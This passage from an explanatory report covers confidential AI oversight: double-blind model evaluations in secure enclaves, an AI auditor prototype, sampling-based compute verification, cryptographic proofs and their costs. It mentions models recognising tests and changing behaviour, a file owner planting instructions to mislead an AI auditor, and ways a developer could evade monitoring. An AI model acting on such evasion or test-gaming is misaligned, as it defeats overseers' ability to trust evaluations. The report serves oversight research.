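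In the trial, the Institute's researcher could see the model's whole architecture, and Anthropic could read the evaluation code. This did no harm with GPT-2, but a developer would not want to reveal the architecture of its latest model. The trial showed that a company and a government body could agree on a computation and run it together. Because the model and the questions were already public, it could not show whether either organisation would trust an enclave with something it needed to protect.

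### The 2026 double-blind tests

Google DeepMind and two outside evaluators ran such a test in 2026 on Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a proprietary Google model, and Google announced the results on 27 August. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, tested the model first, followed by Singapore's AI Safety Institute.

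AVERI's questions came from the reserve set of AILuminate, a safety benchmark produced by MLCommons. No model had ever processed them. They covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. Singapore's institute used its own private set, written to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore.

For AVERI's test, Google streamed the model's weights into an enclave on a single H100 in its own cloud. AVERI encrypted the questions, decrypted the replies and graded them itself. It saw what the model wrote, as any user would, without obtaining the weights.

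In the tests described in *Double Blind Evals*, a joint technical report, organisations with real secrets to lose put them in the same enclave, a substantial advance in method since 2024. The report gives no scores, so readers can't learn from it how safe the model is. All its authors belong to organisations that took part, so it should be read as the participants' account of their own work.

The report describes three weaknesses. First, rewriting Gemini to use only open-source components would have taken too much engineering, so the evaluators could not inspect all the code or confine it to an approved list. Google told AVERI, which accepted this. Second, the operating system's source code is open and outsiders have validated how Google builds it, but they cannot reproduce the individual builds because those require Google's private signing keys. Third, Google's own services signed and verified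 the attestation.

These weaknesses matter more because Google was both the cloud operator and the company under test, and it also helped to verify the evidence. The usual argument for trusting an enclave is that the cloud operator and the chip's manufacturer would have to collude to break it. The August announcement says that Google cannot see the evaluators' prompts, but according to the technical report, this depends partly on trusting Google.

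The arrangement still protects well against accidents, such as test questions leaking from a server log into the next model's training data. It is weaker against a developer that deliberately cheats, so an audit at AAL-4, the level at which Brundage and colleagues expect auditors to rule out material deception, could not rely on it. Running the test in another company's cloud and having an independent body verify the attestation would make the evaluators less dependent on the developer, but they would still need a way to check the hidden code.

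Even a flawless double-blind test would not prove that the tested model is the one customers use, because an enclave would test a substitute in the same way. The enclave could record a fingerprint of the model's weights, and the evaluator could compare it with a fingerprint from the system that serves customers, but that second fingerprint would also need to be trustworthy. Bucknall and colleagues leave robust cryptographic guarantees to the longer term and suggest starting with an arbitrary identifier for each version, which would reveal nothing about the model. If the developer assigns that identifier, the evaluator still has to rely on the developer's honesty.

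When a test runs inside an enclave, fewer people can notice if its questions are poorly chosen. To address this, Bucknall and colleagues propose that an accreditation body could vet evaluators, or that evaluators could be more open about tests in less sensitive fields. A developer can also mislead people without seeing any questions. *Double Blind Evals* cites a study of a public leaderboard on which one leading developer tested 27 private variants of its models and then published the top scorer. To prevent this in a double-blind system, the parties would have to agree beforehand how many versions the developer may submit and who may publish the scores.

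Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) warns that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and adapt their behaviour, which undermines evaluations that look only at outputs. An enclave does not prevent this, because it hides the questions from the developer but the model still has to read them.

### Larger models and deeper access

The Gemini test fitted on one chip, but the largest models need many machines working together. *Double Blind Evals* names clusters of enclaves as the next step. The 2024 trial's report warned that large clusters create new ways for information to leak, because the timing of messages between chips might reveal something about the model. It is too early to assume that a method that worked for Flash Lite will work for a developer's most capable system. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026)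 describes a general gap between the secure auditing infrastructure that is possible and what anyone has put in place. Computing power is only part of the difficulty, since *Double Blind Evals* identifies legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck.

In March 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US government's standards agency NIST, signed a research agreement with OpenMined. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) says that the partners will use PySyft to study evaluations in which the data, model or benchmark must stay confidential, and that the findings will inform voluntary standards. Its examples are measurements of how AI affects workers and their productivity, so the research may be useful well beyond tests for dangerous behaviour. The announcement contains no results.

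Neither pilot let evaluators see the model's internal calculations. White-box access opens all of a model's internals to the evaluator, and grey-box access opens some of them. Both are harder to protect than a test of outputs, because the signals an evaluator wants to study could reveal the developer's secrets. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) examines how outsiders could carry out such evaluations securely. Farrell works at Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank that has since published a white paper with a grey-box design based on enclaves.

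*Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) outlines the design. An evaluator would use a fixed set of tools inside the enclave, while a separate layer would restrict and monitor the data that leaves. With these tools, the evaluator could record the model's activations, which are its intermediate calculations, or alter them to see how its behaviour changes. The evaluator could also see which specialised parts of the model handle a given input, and measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in the input.

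*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* describes a very similar architecture. A standard interface gives evaluators analytical signals without the raw weights, and controls on outgoing data limit how much of the model anyone could extract. According to the paper, the underlying enclave technology is ready for use, but the layer designed for evaluations still has to be built and tested.

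Pour Demain has started that work. McCann-Sayles and Verma report that it ran GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters, in an enclave across eight NVIDIA H200 chips. It used vllm-lens, the UK institute's open-source tool for examining a model's internals. The setup worked, but took about a third longer than running the same tools without an enclave. The trial is the best evidence so far that enclaves can handle large models, though a large cluster has far more than eight chips. McCann-Sayles and Verma work for Tinfoil, which makes the enclave product Pour Demain used, so they have a commercial interest in the method's success.

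An evaluator may not always need to take internal signals out of the enclave. Goyal and colleagues got most of the benefit for lie detection from a single layer, so an evaluator could run its own probe on that layer inside the enclave and release only a score. The developer would have much less to worry about, but the evaluator would have to know beforehand what it was looking for. Follow-up requests like those of the Hugging Face investigators would be slow and awkward in a system where both sides must approve every computation in advance.

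## How can a developer's conduct be monitored without exposing its records?

A double-blind test shows how one model behaved on one occasion, but many promises in AI oversight are about what a company does between tests. A developer may promise to keep its safety filters on for every customer, or not to train any model above an agreed size. The evidence of whether it keeps these promises is in server logs, code, configuration histories and staff messages, which grow every day and can be as sensitive as the model itself.

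Questioning a developer's product from outside reveals little about whether the developer keeps such promises. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, that checks on a public product miss any model the developer uses only in private. A model's answers also don't show how the developer trained it. A checker therefore has to read the developer's records, or have something read them on its behalf.

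### An AI system as the auditor

In Forethought's sketch of confidential monitoring, the jointly hired AI auditor does this job. Suppose the bank in the earlier example also requires that the developer never switch off the safety filter on the bank's account. The two companies might agree to ask the auditor whether anyone disabled the filter in the past three months. The auditor goes through the developer's records and asks for anything that seems important and may be missing. Both companies receive its report, and the developer's data are then deleted from the auditor's servers.

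Besides answering the agreed questions, the report states how confident the auditor is that it had good access to the data and that nobody tried to distort its conclusions. This is essential because "no sign that the filter was off" means little if three weeks of logs are missing. Deletion is the main advantage over a human auditor, who would still remember what the logs contained. Both companies need evidence of the deletion. Forethought's more ambitious versions would therefore run the auditor on hardware that can prove which program it is running, as the enclaves in double-blind tests do.

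Forethought imagines a permanent arrangement for public oversight in which an institution routinely deposits its operational data in a sealed environment, where AI systems compare the data with its public statements. People would see only the more serious and better-supported discrepancies, and the institution could submit further data in reply. Forethought thinks current systems could do the basic comparison fairly reliably. It is less sure that they could check very large amounts of data without making false accusations, a few of which could badly damage an honest institution.

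### Agentic Witnessing

Rowstron (2026), in *Agentic Witnessing*, built a prototype that works much like Forethought's auditor. Rowstron works at ARIA, a British public agency that funds research. The prototype has three AI agents: one serves the owner's files, one asks questions for the checker, and the auditor sits between them, in a design that places it inside an enclave. An audit runs as follows:

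1. The owner computes a hash of every file and gives the auditor a signed list. If a file later fails to match its hash, the auditor stops, so the owner can't rewrite files after seeing where the questions are leading.
2. The owner sets limits, for example 40 questions in a session and 50 searches or file requests for each question. The auditor enforces them, and both sides can inspect its code.
3. The checker's agent breaks a broad question into narrow ones that have a true or false answer.
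4. The auditor searches and reads the files, then replies "true", "false", "unsure" or "error", without an explanation.
5. The owner's agent and the auditor sign a running hash of everything they exchange, so neither can later deny or alter it. At the end, the auditor encrypts its full reasoning so that only the owner can open it, perhaps to defend itself in court.

The four permitted replies put a ceiling on how much a malicious checker can learn. One reply out of four carries at most 2 bits of information, so a session of 40 questions can reveal no more than

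40 × log₂ 4 = 80 bits

The limit of 80 bits per session is too low to extract a 256-bit encryption key in one session, but four sessions would allow 320 bits. For regular monitoring, the owner would need a limit covering the whole contract, or a right to approve questions, which Rowstron suggests as an easy extension.

Rowstron tested the system on 21 published computer science papers whose code is public, treating the code as if it were private. The checker's agent had to establish whether the code implemented the paper and whether there was good evidence that the paper's results came from that code. Three broader questions covered whether the code was complete and tested, whether it was of production or prototype quality, and whether its cryptography was correct. Each audit took 20 to 85 minutes and 23 to 54 narrow questions. Seven of the 21 audits would have exceeded a budget of 40 narrow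 questions for the whole audit.

On the two questions about the paper, the system answered yes in 37 of 42 cases, and Rowstron's inspection suggested that the other five answers were correct. When Rowstron gave the checker's agent a wrong paper for each project, all 42 answers were no. The system could clearly tell a matching project from an unrelated one, but this is much easier than spotting a small, deliberate deception.

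Answers to the broader questions were less stable. These questions concerned only the code, which was the same in both runs, yet 18 of the 63 answers (29 per cent) changed. Rowstron's figure of less than 20 per cent is right only if the total includes the questions about the paper. Rowstron also compared the answers with those of Gemini CLI, a coding tool with full access to the files, and found 11 disagreements, all on the broader questions. In one, the auditor had judged a project complete, but Gemini CLI found that its source files were empty skeletons. The comparison is only a rough guide to accuracy because both systems used the same underlying model and may share its mistakes. Still, a contract should specify narrow questions such as "was the filter on?" rather than broad ones such as "is the filter well maintained?"

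A test on the prototype's own code is closer to monitoring whether a developer keeps its promises. An early draft of the paper described the limit on questions before anyone had programmed it. When Rowstron had the system compare the draft with the code, it reported that the limit was missing from the code. An auditor could likewise find that a developer's software lacks a safeguard described in its published policy.

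The prototype doesn't yet protect secrets. Rowstron simulated the enclave and its attestation on an ordinary processor, and the auditor sent what it read to Google's Gemini model over the internet. An AI developer probably wouldn't let an auditor send its code to a competitor. The design also allows for a smaller model that runs entirely inside the enclave, but the published results don't cover it. They show that an AI auditor can answer useful questions about code in a few words, but not how well it would do so under real confidentiality.

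### Fabricated evidence

A hash shows that a file hasn't changed since its owner made the list, but the file may have been false from the start. A reader commenting on Forethought's essay objected that generative AI makes plausible false evidence easy to produce, and asked what would stop a monitoring system from gradually giving such evidence legitimacy.

One of the essay's authors accepted the difficulty but said the auditor would eventually have to explore for itself, and might need internet access and robots with cameras to check some basic facts about its surroundings. Someone could still try to counterfeit everything the auditor saw, but the author thinks faking a world that stays consistent while the auditor explores it would be vastly harder.

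The reader still objected that cameras can't show whether a series of actions counts as compliance or evasion. The author replied that a capable system could draw inferences from what it observed, and that such hard-to-observe matters were not the main intended use. This reply seems fair for physical facts, such as how many servers are in a building, but it is weaker for a promise about software settings, where the evidence is files that the developer controls.

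Independent copies make fabrication harder. The bank, for instance, has its own record of the requests it sent and the replies it received, and a forged log would have to match that record.

An owner can also try to manipulate the auditor by hiding in a file an instruction to ignore errors. Rowstron's system doesn't prevent this, because the auditor has to read the files to do its job. But the planted text becomes part of the signed record, and the checker can ask whether the files contain such instructions. The threat of later exposure may deter a company that fears a lawsuit. However, the owner holds the readable version of the record, so the checker would probably need a contract or a court order to get it.

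### Recomputing a random sample

Monitoring a company's computers relies less on what the company writes about its own conduct. Most work on this method concerns agreements between states, where distrust is greatest. A government is unlikely to limit its AI development if it can't tell whether a rival is doing the same. Harack, Trager and colleagues note in *Verification for International AI Governance* that late in the Cold War, new ways of verifying missiles helped make arms control treaties possible, including the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces.

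*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya's 2026 working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a design that could be added to existing data centres. It places network taps on the cables that connect a group of AI servers to the outside world. Each tap hashes the passing traffic and sends only the hashes to the checker. A hash doesn't reveal the data, but it serves as a commitment, so the developer can't later pass off different data as the original. The developer keeps the data and notes what each stretch of traffic was, such as a reply to a customer.

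Later, the checker picks some of the hashes at random. The developer must enter the matching data, along with the details needed to repeat the computation, into a sealed group of computers inside its own facility. At least three separately sourced systems rerun the computation. The developer's side trusts one, the checker's side trusts another, and a third party trusts the last. The systems compare their results with the recorded output and check that the work followed the agreed rules, such as using a model on an approved list. Both sides see the verdict, which leaves the sealed group only if all the systems agree.

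If an agreement capped the size of training runs, a developer might falsely label some training as ordinary replies to customers. The systems would detect this when they tried to reproduce those replies and failed. Because the hashes remain valid, the checker could also re-examine old records with better inspection software. A developer that cheated would therefore have to anticipate future inspection methods as well as current ones.

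Repeating a computation exactly is difficult because AI chips round their results, and the rounding depends on the order in which a chip adds the numbers. The developer therefore has to log details such as the chip type, the software version and how many requests the chip processed together. A developer that can't supply data matching a hash fails the check outright. If the data match but the repeated computation gives a different result, the two sides have to investigate whether the cause is a false record or a technical fault.

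Cankaya uses several systems because rival states are unlikely to trust a commercial enclave, whose maker might be unable to resist pressure from its own government or a foreign one. Harack and colleagues are more open to enclaves. In their proposal, either enclave features on AI chips or devices in the network produce the commitments, and the checks run in a neutral data centre that the parties build and secure together. Sensitive data must therefore leave the developer's premises, although in encrypted form. Cankaya's design keeps that data on site.

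### How many records to check

The checker needs to examine only a small sample. Let *p* be the share of records that are false and *n* the number that the checker draws independently at random. The chance that the sample contains at least one false record is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If 1 per cent of the records are false and the checker draws 300, the chance is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent. Cankaya gives these values:

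| Records checked | Chance of a catch if 1% are false | Chance of a catch if 0.1% are false |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.4% | 9.5% |
| 300 | 95.1% | 25.9% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 63.2% |
| 3,000 | Almost 100% | 95.0% |

The formula doesn't include the total number of records, so a huge company needs no more checks than a small one for the same confidence about the share of records that are false. But a small share of a huge total can still be many records. Cankaya gives the example of a fleet of 200,000 chips that handles about 17 billion requests a day. If 0.1 per cent of its records were false, there would be 17 million false records a day, and 300 checks would find none of them about three times in four.

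Continuing the checks helps if the cheating also continues. Running 300 checks a day for ten days gives a total of 3,000 and raises the chance of catching it to 95 per cent. A brief violation is much harder to find. If the developer switched off the bank's filter for one afternoon, a random sample of all its traffic would almost certainly miss it. Sampling therefore suits a limit on large-scale training better than a promise that something will never happen, unless the checker can sample from a much narrower set of records.

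The formula also assumes that every check on a false record exposes it. If a check works only half the time, 300 checks catch a 1 per cent violation with a probability of about 78 per cent. Checks can also raise false alarms. If one honest record in 1,000 fails for technical reasons, 300 checks have a 26 per cent chance of producing at least one. A cheat could blame a real violation on such a fault, while a checker who treated every fault as cheating would soon destroy the agreement. Cankaya wants the parties to test the system for typical faults beforehand and agree on how to escalate an investigation.

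Even a modest chance of detection may be enough to deter a party that wants to keep its cheating secret. Under Cankaya's rule, cheating isn't worthwhile if the probability of being caught, multiplied by the loss from being caught, exceeds the expected gain. The loss has to be about four times the gain if the chance of detection is 26 per cent, but only slightly larger than the gain if the chance is 95 per cent.

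### The completeness problem

Sampling can show that the supplied records are true, but not that they are complete. Suppose a developer does its forbidden training on servers without taps and reports everything else honestly. None of the supplied records is false, so the checker won't find a false one however many it samples. Harack and colleagues describe a similar problem with inspecting any information system, since its owner may secretly keep a parallel one.

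Baker and colleagues therefore separate checking declared work from ruling out undeclared work. To rule out undeclared work, the checker has to account for all the computing in known data centres and establish that no large data centres are hidden.

Within a known data centre, network taps commit to all the traffic on a cable, whether or not the developer declares it. Traffic that the declared work doesn't explain would then reveal undeclared work. But this works only if data can leave only through the tapped cables, and a determined cheat might send it by radio or through the power lines. Cankaya suggests using enclosures, filters and deliberate electronic noise to reduce any hidden channel to less than a few kilobits per second, since eliminating it completely is much less realistic.

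The servers might also do extra work that sends little data out. The checker could estimate total computing from power use and compare it with the declared work, although Baker and colleagues warn that small projects could hide in the margin of error. The checker could also use a memory challenge, which fills a machine's memory with random data and demands randomly chosen pieces within a strict time limit. A machine using some of that memory for something else would have to fetch the missing pieces from elsewhere and would answer late. The challenge interrupts normal work, and as far as Cankaya knows, nobody has yet shown that network timing can distinguish one server's memory from another's.

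Inspectors could look for undeclared equipment in the building. Harack and colleagues think methods from nuclear arms control would work well here, including monitored entrances, random visits and inspections at the checker's request. Sensors could reveal tampering without revealing what the chips are computing.

Monitoring devices in known data centres can't detect a secret one elsewhere. To find secret data centres, the proposals rely on satellite images, intelligence agencies, interviews with staff and protected whistleblowers. Baker and colleagues consider these methods relatively simple or well established but aren't sure they would work, because success depends largely on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. Their study covers only operations that use thousands of advanced chips for several months, and a smaller operation could escape most of the methods they describe.

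It is easier to show that the evidence is complete when the promise is narrow. The bank cares only about its own account and already has a copy of the traffic. Verifying a cap on all of a developer's training requires evidence about every place where training could happen. Most of the people such a cap would protect also have no contract with the developer.

### What exists so far

Some of the components are already sold, but nobody has yet assembled and tested a complete system that parties who distrust each other could use to monitor AI computing.

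| Component | State | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Network taps and traffic recorders for stock exchanges, telecoms and defence | In commercial use | One product gained US defence certification in December 2024 |
| Enclave features on some leading AI chips | In commercial use | Available by 2025 |
| Device that removes hidden signals from network traffic | Research prototype on a programmable switch; no purpose-built version | 2020 |
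| AI auditor limited to four replies | Prototype with a simulated enclave | April 2026 |
| Exact recomputation of a small language model's output | Proof of concept | June 2026 |
| Neutral data centre that rival states build together | Proposal | 2025 |
| Cankaya's full system of taps, sampling and separate checking systems | Proposal | 2026 |

In their 2025 report, Harack and colleagues judged that states could not yet verify compliance with rules on data-centre computing, but could after five years of serious effort. Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get around both the chip-based methods and the external devices until research makes substantial progress. Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews need little new technology, so they could start much sooner.

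## What must be paid at the start, and what does each further use cost?

Unlike a staff interview, a tool that protects secrets needs machines, software, contracts and tests before anyone can use it. These make up the upfront cost *F* in Forethought's argument. Engineers have measured the computing part of the marginal cost *c* quite carefully. Staff time and most of *F* are harder to measure because they depend on which organisations are working together and how much they already trust each other.

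### Upfront costs and who bears them

| Upfront cost | Who normally bears it | What later users can reuse |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware with enclave features | The developer or its cloud provider | The same machines, until models outgrow them |
| Software that runs, restricts and records the test | The tool's builder, plus the developer for adapting its own model | The general tool, but not one developer's adaptations |
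| Security review | Both sides | Published findings about open code |
| Legal negotiation | Both sides | A standard contract, if others accept its terms |
| Test design | The evaluator | The questions, while they stay secret and difficult |
| Standards and accreditation | Industry bodies, governments and donors | Nearly all of it |
| Auditor training | The evaluator | The skills, until staff leave or methods change |
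| Earning the parties' trust | Both sides and the tool's builder | A public record of successful use |

Hardware is often the easiest cost to cover. *AViD Workshop 2026* points out that modern processors and some AI chips already support remote attestation, so a developer that owns or rents such chips may not have to pay for extra hardware. In the 2024 enclave trial, each organisation also needed a small cluster of ordinary servers and a change to its firewall, a trivial expense for a large AI company.

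Adapting a proprietary model can cost much more than installing the tool. Google avoided some of this work in the 2026 tests by leaving in code that the evaluators could not inspect. A low setup cost may therefore partly reflect a developer's choice to accept weaker assurance.

Negotiation is also expensive, but its cost is hard to see. Trask and colleagues intended to judge the 2024 trial partly by its bureaucratic burden, which they defined as the time each organisation needed to collect its approvals. They report no figure for this, but the approvals probably took far longer than the 28-minute session.

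Test design is an upfront cost that a privacy tool can spread over more tests. Suppose, for illustration, that an evaluator spends $500,000 writing a set of dangerous requests. If the developer reads them during the first test, the evaluator may have to write new ones for the next. If an enclave keeps them secret through 20 tests, the design cost falls to $25,000 a test. Comparing a double-blind evaluation with an ordinary one only on computing costs would miss this possible saving.

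Standards and training serve many audits. Brundage and colleagues want an accreditation programme for auditors and a non-profit body to supervise them, modelled on the board that oversees company auditors in the United States. Somebody would have to set up both before the first accredited audit, and much of the setup cost would be the same for ten audits as for a thousand.

### What an enclave adds to each run

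Enclave computing adds little to the response time when the model is large and engineers have configured the software well. *Mind the Trust Gap*, a 2025 post by Biderman, Narayan and Ré from Stanford's Hazy Research group, reports timings for models run on an NVIDIA H100 with and without its enclave features. For a model with 32 billion parameters and inputs of about 8,000 tokens, the enclave added less than 1 per cent to the response time. A model with 3 billion parameters ran about 28.5 per cent slower when it handled 4 to 16 requests together. The AI chip calculates as fast as before, but the system has to encrypt all instructions and data that pass between it and the main processor. Encryption takes up a larger share of the time when the calculation is short.

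Checking the attestation added 2 to 6 seconds at the start of each session, which hardly matters for a test of 1,000 questions. The overhead grew with batches of 32 or more requests, which an evaluator might well use. The software was an unaudited prototype, and users still had to trust Microsoft because of how its cloud was set up.

The largest models need several chips, and enclaves can now span the chips within a single machine. In June, Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran models across eight newer B200 chips, and Pour Demain's trial used eight H200 chips. Papers disagree about this capability. In April, Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, repeated an earlier finding that enclave features on AI chips did not yet support it.

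| Workload in an enclave | Hardware | Added cost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-billion-parameter model, long inputs | 1 H100 | Under 1% more response time | Biderman and colleagues |
| 8-billion-parameter model, 4 to 16 requests together | 1 H100 | About 4.6% slower | Biderman and colleagues |
| 3-billion-parameter model, 4 to 16 requests together | 1 H100 | About 28.5% slower | Biderman and colleagues |
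| 229-billion-parameter model, mostly generating text | 4 B200s | About 1.5% less output | Asad and Grunseid |
| The same model | 8 B200s | About 3% less output | Asad and Grunseid |
| Training | 8 B200s | 10% to 13% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Poorly configured software, or long inputs with short replies | B200s | 30% to 40% | Asad and Grunseid |

Asad and Grunseid compared runs on the same machine with the enclave features switched on and off, so differences in equipment cannot explain their results. Both work at Confidential.ai and probably have a commercial interest in reporting a low overhead. They say NVIDIA independently reports a similarly low overhead, but NVIDIA probably has the same interest because it sells the chips.

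Much of the gap between overheads of 30 or 40 per cent and 1 to 3 per cent comes from engineering. On a single chip, fixing the software and sending the chip many instructions at once cut the overhead from more than 35 per cent to less than 1 per cent. A builder can therefore spend more at the start to make each use cheaper, and other users can copy the fixes. The work is harder than usual because enclaves are designed to disable some of the tools engineers use to find slow code.

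Asad and Grunseid did not measure how long it takes to start an enclave or check its attestation, or what it costs to link several machines, which they expect to be harder. Frontier training uses hundreds or thousands of chips, so their results give little evidence of what it would cost to protect a complete training run. Examining a model's internals also seems to cost more than testing its outputs, since the tools for it ran about a third slower in Pour Demain's enclave.

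### What a cryptographic proof costs

A cryptographic proof lets a checker confirm a calculation without trusting a chip manufacturer. Until recently, such proofs were far too slow for large models. *DiFR* (2025) cites one system that took about 2,646 seconds to prove each token produced by a model with 7 billion parameters.

Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, reports a system that proved a 4,096-token request to a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds on one graphics chip, at a cost of 6.4 cents. It was 40 to 64 times faster per parameter and token than zkLLM, an earlier system, but proving still took 41 to 50 times as long as running the model.

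Proofs can be affordable for an audit even if proving all of a developer's traffic would be far too expensive. At 6.4 cents each, proofs for the 1,000 requests in the earlier refusal test would cost $64. Proving all 17 billion daily requests in Cankaya's example of a large fleet would cost about $1.1 billion a day, while proving a random sample of 300 would cost about $19. These figures are only illustrative, because a leading developer's models may be much larger and its requests may be shorter or longer.

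Solberg's price is low, but each proof reveals some information about the model's weights, and about 19,000 proofs would reveal all of them. At 300 proofs a day, this would take around two months, so the system is suitable only for models whose weights are already public. Each proof is about 140 megabytes and takes 19 seconds to check on one processor core.

The system also proves the output of a modified model that uses only whole numbers. In one test, the modified model's most likely next token matched the original's at 86.3 per cent of positions. For two other models, the modified versions scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on standard tests of knowledge and arithmetic. A developer would have to serve the modified version to customers for the proofs to apply to what they receive, and any loss of quality would last as long as the developer served it.

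Anthropic's FlashProve is a system that does hide the weights. According to Solberg, it proves outputs of a model with about 400 billion parameters, about 16 billion of which are used for each token. By default, it checks only one token in each proof. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, puts FlashProve's proving time at 71 to 93 times what an ordinary system needs to process the same input. The figure isn't directly comparable with Solberg's 41 to 50 because the two use different baselines.

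Stronger guarantees cost more. In a recent single-author preprint, Song proposes proving only a random sample of the computation, with 315 samples at the standard setting. At that setting, a provider could skip almost half of the computation in every reply and still pass. Lowering the share a provider could skip to a tenth would take 2,073 samples and make each proof about 6.6 times as expensive. The main demonstration used a model with only 0.6 billion parameters.

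Lighter checks can take almost no computing time. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) compares zkLLM, which took 388 seconds to prove one run of a 7-billion-parameter model, with a method that checks a small part of the calculation. The lighter method took 5.8 milliseconds to record a commitment to the whole calculation, and far less to produce each piece of evidence. Its proof was larger, at about 3.4 megabytes compared with zkLLM's 183 kilobytes, and a single check can miss an error in the parts it doesn't cover.

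Some proof systems must be set up separately for each model. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a paper on proofs about training, committing to the weights took 124 to 142 seconds per billion parameters, or about half an hour for a 13-billion-parameter model. Each later check of 512 tokens took up to 130.6 seconds. The commitment covers one set of weights, so a developer has to make a new commitment after an update.

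### Records, reviewers and delay

Monitoring over time requires storage, because a checker may later ask for any record. In *Trusting What You Cannot See*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the storage and extra training time needed to monitor fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model to a particular use. Their system saves intermediate results, and an enclave later repeats randomly chosen blocks of the training. For language models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, the system added 11 to 36 per cent to training time and produced 131 to 304 gigabytes of records for every 2,048 training examples. If storage grew in proportion, fine-tuning the larger model on 100,000 examples would produce about 9 to 15 terabytes of records.

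Larger blocks reduce the storage and training time but make some kinds of cheating harder to catch. In one setup, checking 5 per cent of the blocks would have an 87 per cent chance of catching a provider that skipped a quarter of the training steps. But checking half the blocks would have only a 50 per cent chance of catching one that changed a tenth of the model's parameters during a single step. A buyer therefore can't judge the price of a check without knowing which violations it can detect.

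Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, argue that recording every action and reasoning step of a company's AI agents quickly becomes impractical, and suggest keeping detailed records only for high-risk uses. Anthropic took a similar approach with its filters for harmful outputs. It runs a light check on all traffic and a more compute-intensive one only on what the first flags, which reduced the filters' computing overhead from 23 per cent to about 1 per cent. Srikumar and Nguyen are writing about companies that monitor their own agents, so a confidential system would add the cost of hiding the records from the checker.

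The cost of human review is harder to reduce. If a checker examines 300 honest records a day and wrongly flags one in 1,000, it will raise about 110 false alarms a year. Assuming each takes 10 hours to investigate, they would take 1,100 hours, more than half of one person's working year. Checking twice as many records would double the work. Confidentiality may also slow each investigation, because the reviewer cannot simply open the surrounding files.

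Losses from delay could exceed all of these costs. Suppose a new model would earn an extra $1 million a day in profit. A ten-day wait for an audit would cost the developer $10 million if it lost those sales for good, and much less if customers bought later. Brundage and colleagues propose periodic deep reviews of things that change slowly, such as company governance, and automated checks of things that change quickly. This would leave less to examine just before a release, although a serious finding could still justify a delay.

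### Published prices and budgets

In the Hugging Face investigation, staff time may have cost less than computing. Even at an assumed $5,000 per person-day, the investigators' 18 person-days on site would cost $90,000, less than a quarter of the $400,000 in credits that OpenAI supplied. However, the credits probably cost OpenAI less than their face value, and the investigators also worked outside those 18 person-days.

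Some verification hardware would be cheap. Ansari cites an estimate that checking the location of AI chips would cost less than $1 million over several years. A few dozen trusted servers would exchange coded messages with the chips and time the replies. Since no signal can travel faster than light, a quick reply shows that a chip is within a certain distance. Location checks would help enforce export controls but would not show what the chips were computing.

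Measuring how much computing a chip does is a much bigger project. Ansari cites estimates of 18 months to 4 years for leading chip companies to develop secure meters, followed by 4 years for enough of the new chips to come into use. One design would use less than 1 per cent of an H100's area, so the extra circuitry would probably be a small part of the cost. Most of the burden would be designing and testing it, then waiting for owners to replace old chips.

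Agreements between states could need even more investment. Harack and colleagues expect some agreements to work with existing hardware and others to require "major investments", for example in specialised equipment and the neutral data centre they propose.

Private investors have started to fund proof systems. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, a start-up called Attestable announced a $20 million seed round. Its early results came from a single H100, and its system could handle only about 16,000 tokens at a time. The size of the round gives a sense of how many sales such a company may need, though it is not the cost of building a finished tool. At ten cents a proof, Attestable would have to sell 200 million proofs to bring in $20 million, and more to cover running costs or make a profit. A few hundred audits a year would fall far short of that volume, though routine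 checks for paying customers could conceivably reach it.

### Spreading the setup cost

The average cost of each use is

*F*/*n* + *c*

where *n* is the number of uses. As an illustration, suppose a double-blind evaluation system costs $6 million to set up and $50,000 each time somebody uses it.

| Number of uses | Setup cost per use | Average cost per use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $6,000,000 | $6,050,000 |
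| 10 | $600,000 | $650,000 |
| 50 | $120,000 | $170,000 |
| 200 | $30,000 | $80,000 |

If the first user has to finance the system alone, it pays $6.05 million. A second user adds only $50,000 to the total cost if it can use the same system. Each potential user therefore has a reason to wait for another to go first, and if they all wait, nobody builds the system.

A supplier could avoid this by charging everyone $80,000 from the start, but it would have to be confident of 200 uses. If only 50 came, it would collect $4 million and spend $8.5 million. Uncertain demand can therefore stop a system that would be quite cheap at full scale. Customers could reduce that risk by promising to buy, without any change to the technology.

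Incompatible systems raise the average cost per use. Suppose four developers each insist on their own chips, contracts and test software, and the 200 uses are split equally among them. Each system then has 50 uses at an average cost of $170,000, and the four developers together spend an extra $18 million on setup. Some duplication could still be worth paying for, because a flaw in one shared system would affect every audit, and competing suppliers might find cheaper methods.

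Frequent model changes add a cost that doesn't shrink as the market grows. Suppose that each new version of a model requires $200,000 of work to adapt the code, review it and commit to the new weights. If *r* is this cost and *k* is the number of uses per version, the average becomes

*F*/*n* + *r*/*k* + *c*

With 200 uses in total and four per version, each use costs $130,000 instead of $80,000. With one use per version, it costs $280,000. Signing up more developers reduces *F*/*n* but not *r*/*k*. This could matter a great deal, because Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a system can make an audit's conclusions misleading within days or weeks. A developer that used the same model code for many versions would keep *r* low, as would a tool that needed few adaptations.

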